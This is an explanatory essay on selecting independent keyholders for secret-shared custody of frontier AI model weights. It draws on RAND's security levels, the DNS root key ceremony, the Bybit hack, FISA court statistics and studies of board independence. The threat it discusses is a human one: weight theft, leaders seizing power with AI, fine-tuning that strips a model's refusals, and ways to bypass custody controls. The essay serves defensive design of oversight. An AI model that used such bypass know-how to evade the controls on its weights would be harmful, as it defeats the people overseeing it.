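# Choosing independent keyholders for shared custody of frontier AI model weights

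## What it means to share custody of model weights

Under shared custody of AI model weights, several keyholders each hold one piece, or key share, of the key that unlocks a trained AI model. A set number of them, called a quorum, must agree before anyone can use the model. This is meant to stop any one person, including the chief executive of the company that built the model, from running the most capable systems alone. Choosing the keyholders is harder than the technical part, which is older and better understood.

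### Weights and the key that locks them

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and they encode what the model can do. Most later work on protecting weights builds on a study by the research organisation RAND (2024), which focused on weights because they combine everything expensive about a model: the computing power, the data and the research. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Someone who obtains the weights therefore avoids nearly all of the development cost. According to RAND, they would then need only enough computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the plan by which the numbers fit together, which a thief might infer from the weights.

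Safeguards offer little protection once someone has a private copy of the weights. A company that serves its model over the internet can watch what users ask and block some of it, but it can't monitor a person who runs a private copy. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adds that a modest amount of further training can remove a model's built-in refusals and leave its abilities intact.

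An obvious precaution is to encrypt the weights, which scrambles the file so that only someone with the key can read it. Controlling access to the weights then means controlling the key. RAND recommends 256-bit encryption even at a fairly modest level of security, and a key of that length takes up 32 bytes, while the weights of a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable in existence) take up terabytes. The drawback is that a key is easier to steal. Weights are hard to steal partly because the file is so large, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has begun to limit how fast data can leave its secure systems, so that a theft of that size would eventually take long enough to notice. Such limits wouldn't catch the theft of a key, which fits on a slip of paper. But a key is also small enough for several people to divide among themselves.

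### Splitting the key

Secret sharing, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, divides a key into shares. The designer chooses how many shares to create and how many are needed to recover the key, and anyone with fewer than that number learns nothing about it. This is better than cutting the key in half, which gives each holder half the digits and makes the rest far easier to guess. Losing either half would also destroy the key.

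A small example with three shares, any two of which suffice, shows how it works. Let the secret be 5. All arithmetic is modulo 11, meaning that only the remainder after division by 11 counts. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a slope at random, say 3, and takes the line

5 + 3x (modulo 11).

At x = 0 the line gives the secret. The shares are its values at the next three points:

- at x = 1, 5 + 3 = 8
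- at x = 2, 5 + 6 = 11, which leaves 0
- at x = 3, 5 + 9 = 14, which leaves 3

The first two keyholders can recover the secret by combining their shares, 8 and 0. The line changes by −8 between x = 1 and x = 2, which is the same as 3 modulo 11, so its slope is 3. Subtracting the slope from the share at x = 1 gives the secret, 8 − 3 = 5.

The first keyholder cannot work out the secret alone. A share of 8 at x = 1 fits a secret of 5 with slope 3, but it also fits a secret of 0 with slope 8 and a secret of 1 with slope 7. Each of the eleven possible secrets matches exactly one slope. Because the slope was chosen at random, the share gives no information about the secret, and more computing power would not help.

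Real schemes replace 11 with a prime number larger than any possible key. To require more keyholders, the designer replaces the line with a curve that takes more points to determine. A "4 of 7" scheme, in which any four of seven keyholders can recover the key, uses a cubic. That allows 35 different sets of four. The key can still be recovered if three keyholders lose their shares, and three who conspire learn nothing about it.

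The basic version of the scheme exposes the whole key to whoever creates the shares and to the machine on which a quorum recombines it. Cryptographers can avoid both exposures by generating the shares jointly and decrypting without ever assembling the key, though these methods are more complicated to run. A larger problem is that the mathematics cannot ensure that keyholders act independently. If a chief executive and two loyal deputies hold the three shares in the example, the scheme constrains none of them, even though it works as designed. Designers can divide shares among constituencies, which are groups with their own interests, such as directors, trustees and staff, but the success of this approach also depends on who the people are.

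### Theft by outsiders and misuse by leadership

There are two reasons to want several keyholders, and they recommend different people.

One threat is theft. RAND asked security experts how likely different attackers were to succeed with different methods, and averaged their answers. For bribing or extorting staff, the average was a 60 to 80 percent chance of success for attackers on the level of a major criminal syndicate, and above 80 percent for the top-priority operations of the most capable states. These are rough judgements, but they suggest that a foreign intelligence service could probably bribe or extort any given keyholder. The natural response is to have few keyholders, vet them, and have the company's security team monitor them. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut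 unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

The other reason is misuse by leadership, meaning the chief executive, founders and senior managers. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that this could lead to the seizure of a country. People who grab power have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse. AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking could do much of their work. The danger lies in exclusive access, because if many parties had such AI, they could check one another.

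The three authors expect access to narrow in two ways. Rising costs and faster progress at the frontier may leave only a few leading AI projects, or one. Within each project, companies will restrict dangerous capabilities for good safety reasons, but chief executives "could demand unrestricted access without monitoring", citing their own productivity or the company's legal exposure. As AI takes over the research, fewer employees will be left to notice. A leader in that position might secretly develop weapons, hack into a state's automated forces, or use AI advice to plan a more conventional takeover. At the time of writing, no rule required companies to disclose what their internal models could do.

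According to the paper, a coup of this kind would require AI far more advanced than existed in April 2025. Nobody has ever staged one, so the argument relies on plausible steps rather than precedent. The early steps look solid, because companies do tighten access and senior people do get exemptions. The step from private use of a powerful model to control of a country is much harder to assess. Even if the full argument fails, shared custody is worth having if one person's unmonitored use of the strongest model would be seriously dangerous.

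Forethought calls for security measures that are "robust to even the most senior insiders". For models without safeguards, it suggests logging all use, requiring permission from several parties, or not training such models at all. It also acknowledges a gap in that technical staff routinely fine-tune models (train them further for a purpose), and any such run could produce a version that ignores the original rules.

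Even well-chosen keyholders cannot protect weights that someone has already unlocked for use, because ordinary hardware must decrypt a model to run it. They also cannot stop leaders who can retrain the model or replace the lock with their own.

Forethought responds to the general worry that leaders can remove safeguards by suggesting that many would-be usurpers may be opportunists. They might act if they had easy private access, but not if they first had to dismantle a well-known protection in front of colleagues. That seems right for some people but no help against a determined usurper.

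Choosing keyholders involves a tradeoff between protection against spies and independence from the company's leadership. An employee who works in the company's building, on its devices and under its monitoring is the easiest keyholder to protect from spies, but leadership sets that employee's pay and can usually dismiss them. A keyholder whom leadership cannot dismiss may keep their share in a safe at home, where the security team has no right to look.

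The conflict is probably smaller than it appears. RAND's experts disagreed about people who can access the weights, and a keyholder need not be able to read or copy them. Under a 4-of-7 scheme, a spy who corrupts one outside keyholder still needs three more shares and the encrypted file. An extra outsider does add some risk of lockout, where too few keyholders are able or willing to provide their shares for legitimate access. Issuing more shares or requiring fewer of them lowers that risk, but either change also gives thieves and leaders more ways to reach a quorum.

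### What developers do now

Existing practice mostly defends against theft. People commonly use RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to describe this protection. Each level specifies a class of attacker and the measures that experts thought necessary to stop it. RAND presents the levels as benchmarks for calibration, not as a formal standard.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures that bear on custody |
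|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic encryption and a log of access |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Stronger encryption, with all keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Several approvers for each full copy of the weights |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Weights in physically separate systems that third parties may never enter |
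| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works with the system alone, and nobody can recover a lost key |

At SL3, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output, at most 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. Each authorised copy of the full weights needs approval from several people, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer. This is a sensible check on a rogue engineer, but it does little to check the executives unless the other approvers can safely refuse. The SL5 rule that nobody works alone resembles the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, but it too does little to check executives if both people answer to the same boss.

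The SL5 rule on lost keys matters for shared custody because whoever controls a recovery system can bypass the keyholders. Without a recovery system, though, a lockout is permanent. RAND also warns that one poorly secured extra copy defeats an otherwise sound system, so splitting a key achieves little while unencrypted copies remain elsewhere in the company.

In May 2025, Anthropic reported that any employee who needs access to model weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get authorisation from a second party at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. This "two-party control" was one of more than 100 security measures that Anthropic adopted or strengthened for its more capable models. It makes stealing one employee's account less useful, but it is weaker than secret sharing because software grants the access, and the software's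 administrators may be able to change its rules. Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state from the threats these measures were meant to stop.

Anthropic's description includes no approver outside the company. Some frontier developer may still have given a key share to someone beyond its control. Companies keep much of their security design private, as RAND acknowledges, and such a scheme might well be confidential.

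RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have since published a first version of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a project to work out how to reach SL5, with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies.

The most relevant proposals concern hardware. In confidential computing, a sealed area of the processor decrypts and runs the model, and even the machine's administrator cannot see inside it. Gekker and colleagues asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank priorities for AI security by importance. Confidential computing came fourth, and a secure weight module came eighth. The module would be a purpose-built device that stores the weights and does all the computing inside a tamper-resistant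 shell, with no function for exporting the weights. The full device is probably several years from production.

Such hardware would reduce the problem of weights already unlocked for use, since they would never be readable outside the chip, but it would not remove the need to choose keyholders. In RAND's version of confidential computing, the chip generates its own key and runs only code that someone has approved and signed in advance. No person then holds the decryption key, and control passes to whoever can sign the code or decide which machines receive the weights. Keyholders could each hold a share of that authority instead of a share of the key. Gekker and colleagues observe that the hardware vendor manages the keys by default in today's sealed processors. They argue that a secure weight module may need a different arrangement, and that its designers should decide early who generates,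 holds and replaces the keys, but they do not propose who that should be.

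## Deciding whether keyholders check a procedure or judge a request

Designers need to decide what keyholders will do before choosing who they will be. A procedural keyholder checks only that a request is authentic and follows the rules, which takes someone careful, honest and available when needed. A judging keyholder also decides whether the company should get what it is asking for, so they must also understand AI models, be able to get the facts, and have the time and nerve to argue with a chief executive. Far fewer people qualify for this second role, and many of those who do probably work in the AI industry or hope to.

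### Three requests

The choice matters least for routine deployment, when a company wants to run a model that has passed its safety process on its usual servers. A keyholder who checks procedure can confirm that the right people signed the approval, that the destination is on an agreed list, and that the file's fingerprint (a short code computed from its contents) matches that of the approved version. A keyholder who judges the request would add little, because someone has already judged the model.

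Emergencies are harder to handle. If a data centre floods, the company may want a working copy of the model in another one that night. Where the rules have an emergency clause, a procedural keyholder checks that an authorised person has invoked it, but it is not their role to ask whether the emergency is real. Yet someone who wanted to get the weights away from normal controls would have good reason to invent one. Encryption reduces the time pressure, because the company can move the encrypted file immediately and the keyholders need only decide whether to unlock it at the new site.

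Finally, the chief executive might ask for a version of the model without safeguards. Safety researchers can have good reason to use such a version, because it lets them measure the worst a model could do, but the request could also be the start of the kind of takeover that Forethought describes. A procedural keyholder refuses if the rules forbid such versions, but has to hand over the share if the rules let the chief executive authorise them, much as the military expects nuclear launch officers to carry out an authentic order without questioning it. Procedural keyholders therefore protect against leadership only as well as the rules do, and leadership usually writes a company's rules.

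### The internet's root key ceremony

The fullest working example of keyholders who check a procedure comes from the Domain Name System, which translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. Digital signatures let a computer check that nobody has tampered with the address it receives, and the chain of signatures starts from a single root key. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, manages this key through its affiliate PTI. Four times a year, people gather at a secure site and use the root key to sign another set of keys. Verisign, the company that maintains the top-level directory, uses those keys to sign the directory during the next quarter.

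Some of those people are outsiders called Trusted Community Representatives. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, a page from the ICANN function that manages the root, lists 21 in active roles, from 17 countries. Fourteen are crypto officers, seven for each of two sites. Each officer keeps a physical key to a safe deposit box at the site that contains a smart card. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of a site's seven officers to activate the device that holds the root key. The other seven representatives each keep a share of a recovery key, which decrypts the backups. If the devices fail, five of the seven shares can rebuild the recovery key.

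The officers cannot reach the device alone. ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people for access: three officers, two people who open safes, a ceremony administrator and an internal witness. ICANN puts the chance of finding a corrupt group that could reach the device below one in a million, assuming 5 percent of these people are dishonest.

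A rough calculation supports this. The chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is about 0.4 percent. Each of the four insider positions has at least two people who can fill it, and the chance that at least one of two is dishonest is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent. Multiplying 0.4 percent by 9.75 percent four times gives a combined chance of about one in three million. But this assumes that people become dishonest independently. The more relevant case for AI companies worried about their own leadership is one in which all four insiders follow an order from the same boss. Then only the officers could stop them, and the chance rises to about one in 270.

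ICANN chooses the representatives itself. According to IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, anyone interested can submit a statement, which staff review when a place becomes vacant. Staff look for integrity, sound judgment and a spread of countries and backgrounds. Strong technical knowledge "is not the primary factor". Representatives must pass a background check and cannot come from PTI, ICANN or Verisign. They are unpaid but can claim travel support and a stipend. Officers become eligible for mandatory retirement after five years, but ICANN retires at most one per regular ceremony, to keep experienced officers at the ceremonies. Recovery shareholders have no term limit, and three of the current seven have served since 2010.

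At a ceremony, the officers watch staff work through a script. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) sets out the steps. The main check is on the file of keys that Verisign wants signed. Either the signing system automatically traces the file to Verisign's previous request, or a Verisign representative known to the participants reads out its fingerprint, in person or over a loudspeaker phone. Staff then sign the file, switch off the signing device and seal everything in tamper-evident bags. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains that Verisign staff and outside auditors also attend, and that one purpose of the ceremony is to let everyone witness the process. ICANN publishes the scripts, logs and photographs.

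The representatives have little formal power to refuse. They are "not contractually bound" to serve, so an officer who objected could stay away. In *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, IANA also expects officers to give feedback during the ceremony and to tell the wider community whether staff conducted it properly, and an unhappy officer could decline to do so. But when something goes wrong, the ceremony administrator alone decides what to do, after consulting the internal witness. ICANN can dismiss an officer who misses a year of ceremonies. If an officer's key is unavailable, staff can force open the box it unlocks, and the policy calls for emergency procedures in case too few representatives are available. The smart cards inside are no further obstacle, because the published policy sets every card's PIN to 11223344.

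So the representatives make it hard to misuse the key secretly, but they probably couldn't stop an operator willing to drill open the boxes in front of witnesses. An AI company that wants its keyholders to have a real veto should give them key shares to store elsewhere, and should have no other way to recover the key.

The arrangement works well partly because the job is narrow. Staff may use the root key only to sign one kind of record (or to prove that they hold it), and each quarter's request looks much like the last. IANA's *DNSSEC Information* lists the 62nd ceremony for August 2026. Requests to use a frontier model vary much more, and a dangerous one can look ordinary. AI keyholders could still unlock a model for a fixed period instead of approving every use, much as a single root key ceremony produces enough signatures for the whole quarter, each valid for at most 21 days.

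### When the screen is wrong

Keyholders who check a procedure are reliable only if they can see accurately what is being requested. On 21 February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, in the largest theft of its kind. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes it to North Korea. Three people had to sign to move the money, and Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a New York Times story, identifies them as the chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives.

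*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs the attack. Bybit collected its signatures through software from another company, Safe. The hackers broke into a Safe developer's computer and planted code that did nothing until one of Bybit's signers went to approve a transaction. The code then showed the signer a routine transfer while sending the signing device different instructions, which gave the hackers control of the account.

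According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, Zhou signed last and later admitted he hadn't checked the details on his signing device. This was careless, but checking might not have prevented the theft. Rivas and colleagues found that the genuine and false instructions looked similar on such devices and that both were hard to read. Bybit had also approved a legitimate transaction of the same unusual type a month earlier.

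Three signatures gave little more protection than one because all three signers relied on the same software. Keyholders who judged the request would have done no better, since any sensible person would have approved the transfer shown on the screen.

Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* recommends simulating a transaction before signing it, delaying large withdrawals and verifying the details through a separate channel. Rivas and colleagues suggest an automatic check against preset rules. Simulation may be the weakest of these safeguards. CertiK reports that a similar deception got past both human review and simulations in the October 2024 theft of about $50 million from another firm, Radiant Capital. Verifying through a separate channel seems more dependable, and the root key ceremony already does this by having someone read the fingerprint aloud.

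For model weights, each keyholder would need a device that the company doesn't control. The device should show in plain words which version the company wants to unlock, where, and for how long. A matching fingerprint would confirm that the file is on the approved list, but not that the model behaves safely. Someone independent still has to test the model before it goes on the list.

### How judging turns into rubber-stamping

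Keyholders who judge requests can also fail less visibly, by approving everything. A well-known example is the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules in secret on government requests to spy on suspected foreign agents. *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* (Clarke, 2018) reports that the court denied 11 of the 33,900 requests federal agencies made between 1979 and 2012, an approval rate of 99.97 percent.

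The court's presiding judge, Walton (2013), replied in letters to Congress that this figure counts only final applications. The government normally submits a draft at least seven days ahead. A staff lawyer questions the government about the draft and writes an analysis of its weaknesses for the judge. The judge then indicates whether approval is likely, and the government can amend or drop the application before it is counted. From July to September 2013, 24.4 percent of matters changed substantively because of the court's questions or actions. Walton acknowledged that deciding what counted as a substantial change, and whether the court had caused it, could be "a judgment call".

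Later figures support the reply. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*, which Congress has required since 2015, counts proposed applications as well as final ones. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) gave both counts for 2025. The court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance, eight of them with modifications. But of the 257 proposed applications it received for electronic surveillance or physical searches, it granted 157 as they stood. It altered or refused the other 100, almost two in five, modifying 82, denying 15 in part and denying three in full.

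Neither count shows how strictly the court reviewed applications. The law professor Stephen Vladeck, quoted in the technology magazine CIO, called the 2013 figure "practically useless" unless we know what the changes were. A high approval rate can mean that judges approve everything with little scrutiny, or that applicants have learned not to bring weak cases. As Walton pointed out, judges in ordinary criminal cases turned down only five of 13,593 wiretap applications from 2008 to 2012, nearly the same rate as the court's. Anyone assessing AI keyholders should ask for draft and withdrawn requests as well as the final votes.

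The court's workload also suggests one way judgment might wear down. Early on, the court averaged about a thousand requests a year, or roughly twenty a week, and under the system Walton described, a single duty judge handles most of a week's work. An AI company that sent every internal use of a model to its keyholders would overwhelm them much faster.

The judges also have limited information, because they hear almost entirely from the government. Walton (2013) explained in his *July 29, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* that the law then gave them no mechanism for inviting outside views. Congress has since provided for outside advisers, and the court's yearly statistics cover their appointments. Keyholders who hear only from a company's own staff would face a worse version of this problem, because the staff built the model and the keyholders may not know what to ask.

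Regular contact can also lead to deference. The court's lawyers spoke to the government daily and sometimes met its lawyers two or three times a week. Texas Public Radio (2013) observed that this could look like working "hand in glove". The same conversations produced the revisions that Walton cited in the court's defence, so it would be better to give keyholders someone else to talk to as well than to cut off contact.

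For an ordinary application, the court writes a statement of reasons only when it refuses, so refusing takes more work than approving. It does keep the staff lawyer's analysis and the judge's notes, which help the next judge if the government seeks a renewal. Keyholders should have to explain their approvals too. Otherwise a busy keyholder has a small incentive to approve every request, and nobody can later tell whether they considered each one.

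### What judgment requires

Keyholders who judge requests need few enough decisions to take each one seriously. A dozen or so a year seems manageable for people with other jobs, while hundreds would require full-time staff. Keyholders also need time for each decision, and the surveillance court's seven-day cycle is a reasonable starting point. The court allows longer for novel or complex matters.

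Keyholders need technical advisers whom they choose themselves and whose pay leadership does not control. The advisers should be able to test the model, since a written summary from the company may leave out what matters. Each keyholder should record brief reasons before learning how the others voted, so that a confident colleague doesn't decide for everyone.

Keyholders can judge badly even under good conditions, and their ordinary work gives little evidence of how well they judge. If nearly every request is legitimate, a keyholder who approves everything will have almost the same record as one who reads closely. Test requests that keyholders ought to refuse would help tell the two apart. CertiK similarly recommends simulated attacks for cryptocurrency signers. Even five tests are quite informative, because a keyholder who spots only half of bad requests has about a 3 percent chance of catching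 all five.

Approving a test request must not unlock anything real. Leadership shouldn't run the tests, because an executive whose improper request was refused could claim afterwards that it had been a test. An outside auditor could prevent this by running the tests and filing a sealed description of each one beforehand. Keyholders should also receive legitimate requests that look odd, or they will learn that refusing is always the safe answer.

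### The case against judging keyholders

The most practical objection to having keyholders judge requests is delay. A company may need to replace a faulty model within hours, and careful judgment takes days. Even the root key's operator, with its simple procedure, expects to hold an emergency ceremony 48 to 72 hours after it is announced. The surveillance court exempts emergencies from its seven-day rule, which saves time but gives applicants a reason to call their requests emergencies.

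The other objection is about legitimacy. Nobody elects keyholders, and a few people who can block a company's main product can also influence its other decisions. A keyholder might offer to release a key share in return for a change in the company's prices, politics or choice of customers. An outside keyholder might have no legal duties to the company, whereas directors do, including those on OpenAI's safety committee, which can delay a release.

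This is a strong argument against letting keyholders judge every deployment, but a weaker one against letting them veto a short list of dangerous requests. Chief executives aren't elected to run the most powerful AI systems without supervision either, and a keyholder with a veto can't order the company to do anything. The list would need to be narrow and written down, with grounds for refusal that exclude commercial and political preferences.

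### Using both kinds

Most companies would probably do best with procedural keyholders for routine work and judging keyholders for exceptions. They could divide the three requests, and changes to the rules, between the two as follows.

| Request | Procedural keyholders check | Judging keyholders decide |
|---|---|---|
| Run an approved model on listed servers | Signatures, fingerprint, destination and expiry date | Nothing, unless a check fails |
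| Unlock a copy at a new data centre in an emergency | A named official declared the emergency, the site meets agreed security standards, and access expires within days | Whether access should continue after that |
| Run a version without safeguards | The request is authentic and complete | Whether the purpose justifies it, who may use it, and under what monitoring |
| Change the rules, including what counts as an approved model | The proposal is authentic and complete | Whether to accept the change |

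Secret sharing makes this division fairly easy to enforce. The company can encrypt the approved version under one key and the version without safeguards under another, with different keyholders and quorums for each. Procedural keyholders then couldn't unlock the more dangerous version even if someone tricked or pressured them. The separation fails if staff can retrain the approved version after unlocking it, so routine access should cover only running the model, ideally on hardware that blocks any other code.

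Leadership will be tempted to describe unusual requests as routine. Procedural keyholders therefore need the power to stop when a request doesn't fit the rules and refer it to someone else, which the root key ceremony leaves to its administrator. They can do this without understanding the model, but they have to be willing to delay a chief executive over a mismatch that everyone else in the room calls a formality, so even procedural keyholders need independence from leadership.

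## Testing whether a keyholder is independent of leadership

A keyholder is independent if they can refuse leadership without losing position, pay, access to information or prospects that leadership controls. An assessor can't observe this until the keyholder first has to refuse, when it may be too late to replace them. Before then, the assessor can find out what leadership could do to a keyholder who refused, and how much the keyholder would mind.

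### Six questions

- Who chose this person? The assessor should ask who first suggested the name, who held the interviews, and whether leadership could have blocked the choice. Appointment by an outside body means little if the chief executive supplied the only candidate.
- Who pays them? Payment includes shares, consulting work, research grants and gifts to the person's employer as well as fees. A sum that is trivial to one candidate may be half of another's income.
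- Who can remove them, and on what grounds? Leadership might also get rid of a keyholder by abolishing the post or by issuing new key shares that leave the keyholder out.
- Who supplies their information? A keyholder should be able to question staff without a manager in the room.
- What social ties do they have to leadership? These include friendships, shared investments and years spent as colleagues.
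- What do they hope for next? Leadership may be able to offer a job, money for a start-up, or early access to models that a researcher needs.

Some of these worries also arise with judges who owe their seats to a politician and auditors who are paid by the companies they audit. Stock exchanges require listed companies to have independent directors, but their rules address a narrower range of worries. The New York Stock Exchange, for example, doesn't count a director as independent if they worked for the company in the past three years or received more than $120,000 from it, excluding board fees, in any year of that period. *It Pays to Have Friends* (Hwang and Kim, 2009) summarizes the usual definition of independence as having no financial or family ties to the chief executive or the company.

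That definition covers most of the question about pay, but not friendship or what a director hopes to do next. Exchanges have separate rules that limit the chief executive's part in nominations, but the company's board decides whether each director counts as independent. Letting the board decide would be a poor arrangement for keyholders, since leadership may sit on it.

### Directors who joined under the chief executive

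Company boards offer the most relevant evidence, because directors are supposed to check a chief executive who often helped to choose them. Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, used American data from 1994 to 1996 to compare companies by how they found new directors. Where the chief executive sat on the nominating committee, or no such committee existed, companies appointed fewer independent outsiders and more "gray" ones, meaning outsiders with conflicts of interest. When these companies did appoint an independent director, their share price responded significantly less well. The weaker response shows that investors expected less of these directors, but it doesn't show how the directors went on to behave.

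In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) studied the companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares, from 1996 to 2010. They measured the fraction of each board that had joined after the chief executive took office, and called these directors co-opted. On average, 47 percent of a board was co-opted, although 69 percent was independent by the usual definition.

Boards with more co-opted directors were more lenient with the chief executive. Raising co-option by one standard deviation, or about three more directors on a ten-person board, was estimated to weaken the link between poor share returns and the chief executive's forced departure by almost two-thirds. It was also estimated to raise the chief executive's pay by 7 percent, about $345,000 a year, without making pay more dependent on performance, and to raise capital spending by 3 percent. The proportion of independent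 directors, which companies usually report, explained little about either dismissals or pay.

Companies often describe a sacking as a voluntary exit, so Coles and colleagues counted any departure before age 60 as forced. One weakness of this measure is that it surely misclassifies some cases.

They also split the independent directors by when each had joined. Oversight was weaker on boards with more independent directors who had joined under the current chief executive, and stronger on boards with more who had joined earlier. This is a little surprising, because the earlier group had hired the chief executive and might have been expected to defend their choice.

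During a typical chief executive's time in office, the proportion of independent directors hardly changes, but newer independent directors gradually replace the older ones. An assessor who only counts independent seats would miss this turnover.

The date a director joined is a less useful test of independence at a company whose founder still runs it, because every director joined under the founder. A new custody scheme has the same problem, since all its keyholders start under the current leadership. In both cases, the assessor has to look at how people were chosen. It would help to see the original list of candidates and find out who removed names from it.

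### Friends and admirers

Social ties are harder to measure than dates. Hwang and Kim studied Fortune 100 companies and looked for links between directors and chief executives, such as a shared university, military service or home region. They found that 87 percent of boards were independent by the usual definition but only 62 percent were also socially independent, so more than a quarter of the boards that passed the usual test failed the social one. Companies whose boards passed both tests paid their chief executives significantly less, and tied both pay and dismissal more closely to performance.

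Measures like these are crude, because two people who attended the same large university may never have met, and close friends may have no connection on paper. A keyholder assessor can do better by asking candidates to declare their ties to leadership and then checking with people who know both the candidate and the leaders.

In *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance* (2012), Fracassi and Tate studied network ties between directors and chief executives across the S&P 1500. More powerful chief executives were more likely to get directors they had ties to. Companies with more of these ties were worth less and made more acquisitions that destroyed value. To get closer to cause and effect, Fracassi and Tate used board changes that followed a director's death or retirement, which are less likely to reflect the chief executive's plans.

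A company can also find a sympathetic outsider without knowing them socially. In *Hiring Cheerleaders* (2012), Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy studied stock analysts who later joined the boards of companies they had covered and counted as independent directors. Their opinions were on public record before they were appointed. About 82 percent of their recommendations had been to buy, compared with 57 percent for other analysts, and their forecasting was relatively poor.

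It's unclear whether the companies sought out admirers or the analysts were trying to win a seat, but either would be a problem when choosing a keyholder. People who comment on AI companies also leave a public record, which an assessor should read. Praise alone proves little, since a company may deserve it. A better sign of independence is that the candidate has criticised this company, or a past employer, when they had something to lose by doing so.

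### When closeness helps

The main argument for friendly directors is that chief executives will tell them more. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), Adams and Ferreira built a mathematical model in which a board both advises the chief executive and monitors them. A chief executive who reveals more gets better advice, but the board can also use the information to interfere. A tougher board gives the chief executive more reason to withhold information, so shareholders can be better off with a friendly one.

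In *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010), Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas studied companies that had to add outside directors under new rules. This reduces the bias that arises because companies normally choose their own boards. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the business and worsened where information was hard to get. A frontier AI company probably belongs in the second group because its work is technical and much of it is secret.

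This is a problem for judging keyholders, but a smaller one than for directors. In the model, a chief executive can withhold information and still run the company. But a chief executive who withholds information can't get a key share from a keyholder who refuses to decide without the facts. Leadership could still give a selective account, but the keyholder's own advisers could check it. The argument barely affects procedural keyholders, because they need so little information about the business.

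Friendliness to the chief executive may also help a company's research, but it doesn't help with custody. *The bright side of co-opted boards* links co-opted boards to more innovation, and suggests that they protect managers' careers when a risky project fails. A keyholder's job is to stop a few dangerous requests, so tolerance for the chief executive's bold ideas is the main thing to avoid.

A chief executive may also respond to tougher outsiders by looking for allies elsewhere. *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?* (Kim and Lu, 2016) found that when regulation made boards more independent, chief executives became more closely connected to their own top executives, through new appointments and existing social ties. This didn't happen at companies where the chief executive's ties to independent directors grew instead. A company that accepts strict outside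 keyholders could fill its staff positions with loyalists, so an assessor should apply the six questions to insiders too, and repeat them when the outsiders change.

### How far the evidence goes

Nobody assigns chief executives to boards at random. When a company does well, its chief executive may earn more, keep the job and gain influence over board appointments. The company's success would then have caused both the higher pay and the friendly board.

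Coles and colleagues tried to deal with this in two ways. They compared each company with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between companies but not changes within them. They also used exchange rules from 2002 that required a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short had to add some, and the newcomers all joined under the sitting chief executive. Co-option therefore rose for reasons that had little to do with how well that person was doing. (A rule meant to make boards more independent thus also made them more co-opted. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (2025) reports that co-opted directors have become more numerous in American companies since that year.)

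The effect on pay still appeared in this test, and the estimate was almost four times as large as before. The effect on dismissals was in the same direction, but the statistical evidence for it was weaker. The effect on capital spending was no longer distinguishable from zero. The method assumes that, apart from the new directors, the wider reforms of 2002 affected both groups of companies in the same way. The large increase in the pay estimate also suggests that the size of the effect is very uncertain, even if its direction is right.

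Choosing your own overseers seems fairly likely to weaken oversight on average, but the size of the effect on keyholders is unknown. These studies measure pay, dismissals, spending and company value, and none covers a person's decision about whether to hand over something dangerous. Refusing a chief executive is probably more like dismissing one than setting their pay, since it means open conflict, and the effect on dismissals is among the largest in the research. But directors decide as a group, and a keyholder acting alone may find it easier or harder to refuse.

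Individuals also vary widely around these averages, with some directors opposing old friends and some strangers giving in at once. An assessor who knows only that a candidate is the chief executive's friend should investigate further and prefer an equally able stranger, but can't conclude that leadership controls the friend.

### How Delaware courts decide

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, and its courts often have to decide whether particular people are independent when a shareholder challenges a deal that benefited someone powerful. Before suing on the company's behalf, the shareholder normally has to ask the board to sue, or show that at least half the directors couldn't consider the request fairly. Judges presume that each director can, unless the shareholder provides specific facts to the contrary.

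Courts' judgments about independence depend heavily on the details of the relationship. In 2016, the Delaware Supreme Court doubted the independence of a director of the games company Zynga who co-owned a private plane with its controlling shareholder. In the 2018 ruling *In re Oracle Corporation Derivative Litigation*, the judge wrote that casual social relationships are not enough to cast doubt on independence, but found that directors' ties to Larry Ellison, the software company's founder, were substantial. In 2021, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of a suit about Facebook because it had failed to cast reasonable doubt on a board majority's independence from Mark Zuckerberg.

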